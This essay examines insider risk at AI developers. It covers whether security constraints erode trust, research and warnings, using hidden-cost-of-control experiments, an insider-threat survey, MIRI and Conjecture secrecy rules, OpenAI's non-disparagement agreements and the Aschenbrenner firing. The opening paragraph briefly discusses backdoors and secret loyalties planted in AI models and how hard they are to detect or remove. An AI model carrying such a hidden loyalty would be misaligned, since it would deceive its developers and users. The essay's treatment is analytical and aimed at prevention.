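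Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without anyone planting them, by learning a false shortcut from their training data. A company that discovered a backdoor might therefore be unable to tell whether an employee had put it there. No one yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. For these reasons, the lack of any proven case of an employee giving a leading AI model a secret loyalty is only weak evidence that no employee has tried.

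The best-documented cases are also of little use for judging safety in the broader sense. Ding and Levandowski took commercial secrets, and most of the Americans in Herbig's study passed on government secrets. Investigators asked who had taken the information and whether taking it was illegal. They had no reason to ask whether the technology was safe, and stopping Ding from copying information about Google's chips would not have made the chips safer.

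Stopping theft can still give a careful developer more time, but access controls don't affect the decisions that determine whether it uses that time well. The Grok incidents come closest to testing whether security measures protect a model's behavior. Within two months of xAI introducing new review rules, Grok failed in a way that didn't require anyone to break them.

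## Whether constraints weaken trust, research and warnings

When a model fails without anyone breaking a rule, as Grok did in July 2025, the company depends on staff to notice the problem and speak up. Security measures could make them less willing to do so. A researcher who feels distrusted may stop doing more than the job requires, and one who has promised never to criticise the company may keep a warning to themselves.

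These costs depend on whether a constraint limits *access* (what a person can open, copy or change) or *speech* (what a person may say about things they already know).

### A game about distrust

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether people give less when someone forces them to give a little. They paired students anonymously for a single round. One student, the agent, received 120 units of experimental money and chose how many to give to the other, the principal, who got two units for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or require a minimum gift, which was 5, 10 or 20 units depending on the group.

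A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when forced, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum. But with a minimum of 5 or 10, a clear majority of agents gave less when the principal imposed it than when left free. The average gift was also lower, so principals lost money by imposing the minimum. With a minimum of 20, about as many agents gave more as gave less, and the average gift hardly changed. Most of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

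An example shows why a higher minimum did less damage. Suppose selfish agents give nothing when free and generous ones give 30. If the principal imposes a minimum of 10, the generous agents are annoyed and give only 15. The principal gains 20 from each selfish agent and loses 30 on each generous one, so the minimum benefits the principal only if more than 60% of agents are selfish. With a minimum of 20, the principal gains 40 from each selfish agent. If the generous agents now give 20, the principal loses only 20 on each, and the minimum benefits the principal as long as more than a third of agents are selfish.

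Kosfeld and Falk also ran a version in which the principal had no choice and every agent had to give at least 10, and the bad reaction disappeared. The agents seem to have resented the minimum itself less than the principal's decision to impose it.

*Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* also reports hidden costs in an experiment where the principal and agent had the same financial interests. These were smaller when the principal controlled the agent through impersonal rules. In another experiment, they disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. This gives an organisation a further reason to apply its security rules to everyone, including executives, since a rule that singles people out is more likely to insult them.

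### Weaker effects in other groups

Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment three times with 364 students in Jena, Germany, and Trento, Italy, using the two lower minimums. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the effect was mostly small and rarely outweighed what the principal gained by forcing selfish agents to give something. The researchers had copied the software and instructions from the original, so neither could explain the difference in results. They concluded that the original result came from the particular students who took part.

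They also asked their students how motivated they would feel in imaginary jobs with and without control. The answers closely resembled those in the original study, and students said control would make them much less motivated. In a further experiment, 228 students received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs of control again outweighed the benefits. People therefore seem to object to control more strongly when their choices don't cost them money. An AI company that surveys its staff about a new security rule should expect them to exaggerate how much less they will work.

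A 2012 version of the research, which added a fourth repetition, largely confirmed that hidden costs exist. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The evidence as a whole also seems mixed. Some people respond badly to control, but it isn't safe to assume that most will, or that control usually does more harm than good.

These experiments could also understate the problem for a small research group. The students were strangers, and Ploner and colleagues cite evidence that people in close working relationships expect more autonomy than people in distant ones. A researcher who has worked beside the same director for five years may take a new restriction more personally than an employee at a company of thousands.

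Even a large loss of goodwill would not settle whether to restrict access to a model's weights. In the game, the principal cares about the average gift, so one generous agent can make up for a selfish one. A company that wants to prevent theft has to worry about the least trustworthy person with access, because one engineer in 500 could sell the weights however honest the other 499 are. The experiments are more relevant to rules about effort, such as minimum hours or detailed monitoring of each day's work, because a safety project depends on people doing more than such rules require.

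### Employees who feel unsupported

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues looked for a similar effect in real organisations. They worked mainly at the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds. They thought that constraints and monitoring were necessary, but that excessive use could alienate staff and make insider threats worse.

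They began with three disgruntled insiders who had deliberately harmed their organisations, and rated how engaged each was in the job, how connected to colleagues, and how well supported by the organisation each felt. All three had felt unsupported. Two had stayed on fairly good terms with their colleagues while betraying their organisation and country, so a friendly office may be a poor sign that everyone is loyal.

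Moore and colleagues then surveyed members of a group that shares information about insider threats. They got usable answers from 23 organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) gives the total as about 90. One person from each of the 23 estimated how often employees committed digital theft or sabotage, how supported employees felt, and how fairly the organisation treated them.

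Organisations with better support reported less misbehaviour. On the best-fitting line, each extra point on support went with about one point less on misbehaviour (a slope of −1.04). The 95% confidence interval was −2.71 to −0.41, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. For fair treatment, the slope was −0.35, with an interval of −0.78 to −0.12. These slopes are not correlation coefficients, so they do not show how closely the organisations' answers followed the line.

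The survey is weak evidence that better support prevents theft. Each respondent estimated both support and misbehaviour, so someone who disliked their employer could have rated it badly on everything. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Theft could also lead to low support, since an organisation that suffers several thefts may become suspicious and its staff may then feel unsupported. Moore and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to other organisations and that they had not shown what caused what.

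They also built a simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 employees, in which disgruntled staff caused roughly six incidents over 20 years. When employees became dissatisfied half as fast and recovered their satisfaction 50% faster, the number of incidents halved. This result mostly follows from the model's assumption that only disgruntled people attack.

*Autonomous Motivation and Information Security Policy Compliance* surveyed 261 employees and found that satisfied employees felt more personal responsibility and complied better with security policies. The link between satisfaction and responsibility was weaker where penalties were severe. The paper recommends moderate deterrence, which a company could apply by keeping its access limits and treating honest mistakes gently.

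*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends fair pay, flexible work and constructive supervision to keep employees from becoming disgruntled. These are good to provide anyway, but they would probably have done little to stop Theodore Hall, who leaked atomic secrets on principle.

### What secrecy cost researchers at MIRI

Researchers who worked under MIRI's confidentiality rules say the rules left them fewer people to think with, a drawback that doesn't depend on anyone feeling insulted.

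One of them belonged to a small team that worked with Soares some years after Taylor left. The team mostly kept Soares's ideas to itself. Its members worried that his way of thinking could help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI, and that it might spread from alignment researchers to OpenAI. The researcher later thought the team had too little evidence for these worries and should have shared more.

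He gave very rough numbers. He put the chance that the way of thinking was useful at 15%. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if members talked to many people without publishing. That made the chance of harm about 2% with care and 7.5% with open conversation. He had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would make the chance of harm about 7% with care and 22.5% with open conversation.

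The benefit of secrecy is the difference between the two figures in each pair. On his later estimate, secrecy lowered the chance of harm by only about five percentage points, compared with nearly 16 on the earlier one. The team had to weigh that against the feedback it gave up. There is a serious argument for secrecy if the team's own chance of a major success was very low, because even a small risk of helping OpenAI could then make the project harmful overall. But he also pointed out that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases, and said the team had spent far too much time discussing how to estimate it.

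As the project went on, he wanted it to become less private. By then the team had specific research directions, and outsiders could have commented on those without learning everything behind them.

Soares replied that the agreement had let the team's leader decide what to keep private, and that the rest of the team had perhaps not understood this, although he had tried to tell them. If so, some of the problems came from confusion about the rule, since researchers who don't know exactly what they may say will probably say less than it allows.

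Another participant in that discussion had heard from a few people that MIRI's confidentiality norms were harmful, and "fairly paralyzing" for some. This account is second-hand. Other MIRI researchers reportedly found it easier to say little than to keep track of what they were allowed to say. Saying little could suit someone who works well alone but badly hurt someone who thinks by talking.

The participant thought it reasonable for Soares and Yudkowsky to work closely only with people who accepted confidentiality, since anyone who found this too burdensome could decline. That defence works for a researcher who knows the terms before joining, but less well for someone like Taylor, who was already at MIRI when the rule against asking colleagues was introduced.

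### How Conjecture tried to limit the cost

Conjecture designed its policy with these drawbacks in mind. It listed reasons colleagues need to share information, such as avoiding duplicate projects and checking that people are doing useful work. It also claimed that 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only because they help other people think.

The policy labels every project secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and they can agree in writing on details to share with others. Private information can be shared with a named group, such as everyone at Conjecture, and public information with anyone. A researcher who wants advice can therefore look up who they may ask, which should reduce the confusion that Soares's team had.

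Employees may tell colleagues that they are working on a secret project, but nothing more. Taylor had argued that MIRI should have allowed this. If asked directly, staff should also admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why.

Under Conjecture's policy, any employee who leaks on purpose loses their job, including senior leaders. The policy treats mistakes more leniently, especially in the first few months, because Conjecture wanted people to report them quickly. Nobody should be dismissed for raising a concern in good faith, unless a leak is particularly egregious. Staff discuss the policy every quarter and can suggest changes at any time.

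Some parts could still do harm. New projects that might conceivably help build more powerful AI are secret by default. Private information can become public only if every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree, so one overcautious member can stop a useful publication. The company's leader, as the one coordinator, knows every secret, much as Soares knew more than the researchers he connected. If someone accuses the leader of leaking, his deputy decides the case.

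The policy also tells staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud instead of in writing where possible. Unwritten ideas are harder to steal, but they leave fewer records for an outside examiner who later tries to find out who ignored a warning. Conjecture published the policy while still testing it, so it is an example of careful design but not evidence that the design worked.

### Problems that staff hide from security officers

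Secrecy can also leave researchers with nobody to turn to when the work distresses them. In the 2021 discussion of Taylor's account, one commenter assumed that armies and intelligence agencies employ therapists who can discuss secret projects with staff. The commenter thought it was a flaw if staff on a project with disturbing subject matter could talk only to a superior.

The person who had defended need-to-know rules agreed this was a real problem, but doubted that intelligence agencies had solved it. As the commenter understood it, an employee with a mental health problem might lose their security clearance and damage their career, which gives them a strong reason to avoid treatment. The commenter called this understanding second-hand and unreliable, but knew of specific cases in which employers had treated financial trouble as a security concern.

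A commenter who had done classified work at an American company described the same incentive. Employees had to tell the security office immediately about any financial or mental health problem. The commenter believed the office would then tell the military, which might withdraw the clearance, and some people lost their jobs when that happened. The commenter had the impression that nobody in the office intended to help, but had not tested it, because neither the commenter nor any close colleague had ever had such a problem.

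Suppose an employee in debt would gain $10,000 from the company's help but lose $200,000 if dismissed. They will keep quiet about the debt if they think disclosing it carries more than a 5% chance of dismissal. The company then doesn't know about the debt, and a foreign intelligence service may be able to pay or blackmail the employee.

This matters for vetting AI researchers because repeated checks rely partly on what people report about themselves. The Army knew too little about Bruce Ivins's psychological history, and harsh rules lead people to hide such a history. An employer could reduce the problem by moving someone temporarily to less sensitive work on full pay, and by letting them talk to a therapist who doesn't report to the security office except in an emergency.

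### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (quoted in Willison, 2024) that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for life. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it, she wrote. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

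OpenAI had used such contracts since at least 2019 and pressed people to sign within a week of leaving, according to HITB's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024). The terms gave the company power over people even after they left.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement in which Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said that he had not known about the provision but should have, and that it had embarrassed him. Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices* reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

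A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. If someone with $3 million in vested equity sees a 10% chance of losing it by speaking, their expected loss is $300,000. Most people would need to be very worried about safety to accept that, and those who did could not easily discuss their situation with others because the agreement itself was secret.

The secrecy also misled everyone outside. Suppose that 20% of departing employees have a serious safety concern. If 90% of those people would speak up when free to do so, the chance that a silent former employee has a concern is

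0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%, and the public can take some comfort from silence. If the agreement means that only 10% of them speak up, the chance is

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80) ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. Silence then says almost nothing. But outsiders who didn't know about the agreement would have gone on taking comfort from it.

OpenAI reversed the policy within days of the Vox report. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual, as NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees.

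The exception for mutual agreements matters because a company is most likely to negotiate them with senior people, who may know the most about its leaders. The speed of the reversal suggests that OpenAI did not need the clause to protect its technology. It could stop former staff from revealing how a model works without forbidding them to criticize the company.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

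A month before the Vox report, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He gave his account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

Aschenbrenner said he wrote an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason.

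The leak OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of concerned another document, about the preparations advanced AI would require. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, and that sharing such documents was normal at the company. OpenAI objected to a passage about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought the company had already discussed in public.

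OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. Both accounts could be partly true, since he may have broken a rule that the company enforced more strictly because his memo had annoyed its leaders. No independent party has published a finding on the case, and outsiders had much the same difficulty judging the dismissal of three safety staff in 2026.

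Colleagues don't know which side is right, but if they believe Aschenbrenner lost his job over the memo, they will hesitate to write one themselves. The memo was about security, so a company that punished such warnings would make its secrets easier to steal.

### Limits on access and limits on speech

The evidence is strongest against constraints that stop people from criticising an organisation or make them afraid to report a problem. OpenAI's exit agreement banned criticism of the company, and OpenAI could have abolished it without giving anyone access to more files. Such a ban would not have stopped an engineer like Linwei Ding from copying documents, but limits on access and better monitoring might have.

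There is much less evidence against least privilege or a two-person rule. The laboratory games involved demands for a minimum gift, and the CERT survey measured how supported employees felt, not how many files they could open. Engineers may find waiting for a second signature tedious, but none of this research shows that it makes them disloyal or careless.

Compartmentalisation is harder to judge because it limits access partly by limiting speech. Forbidding a researcher to describe a project to a colleague protects the secret but also removes a possible critic. The accounts from MIRI suggest that this can damage research, at least when the limits are vague and the danger is speculative. A company can more easily justify secrecy about a specific method that would clearly help a rival than about a researcher's general way of thinking.

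Short access lists also make it more important that the people on them can speak. Suppose that 25 people see the results of a dangerous test, that each has a 10% chance of noticing what is wrong, and that half of those who notice would report it. Each person then has a 5% chance of giving a warning, and the chance of at least one warning is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72,

or about 72%. If fear of losing their job or equity means that only one in ten of those who notice would report it, the chance falls to about 22%. To get back to 72%, the company would have to show the results to about 128 people, and most of the protection from a short list would be gone.

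These figures are invented and assume that people act independently. But if a company lets very few people see its most dangerous work, it needs every one of them to feel safe reporting problems. It can forbid them to publish a training method and still allow them to tell the board, a regulator or an outside evaluator that the method is unsafe. Whistleblower laws now protect some of these reports, but they don't cover every employee or reports to every recipient. Where the laws don't apply, staff have to judge whether reporting is safe by what their contracts say and what happened to the last person who spoke up.
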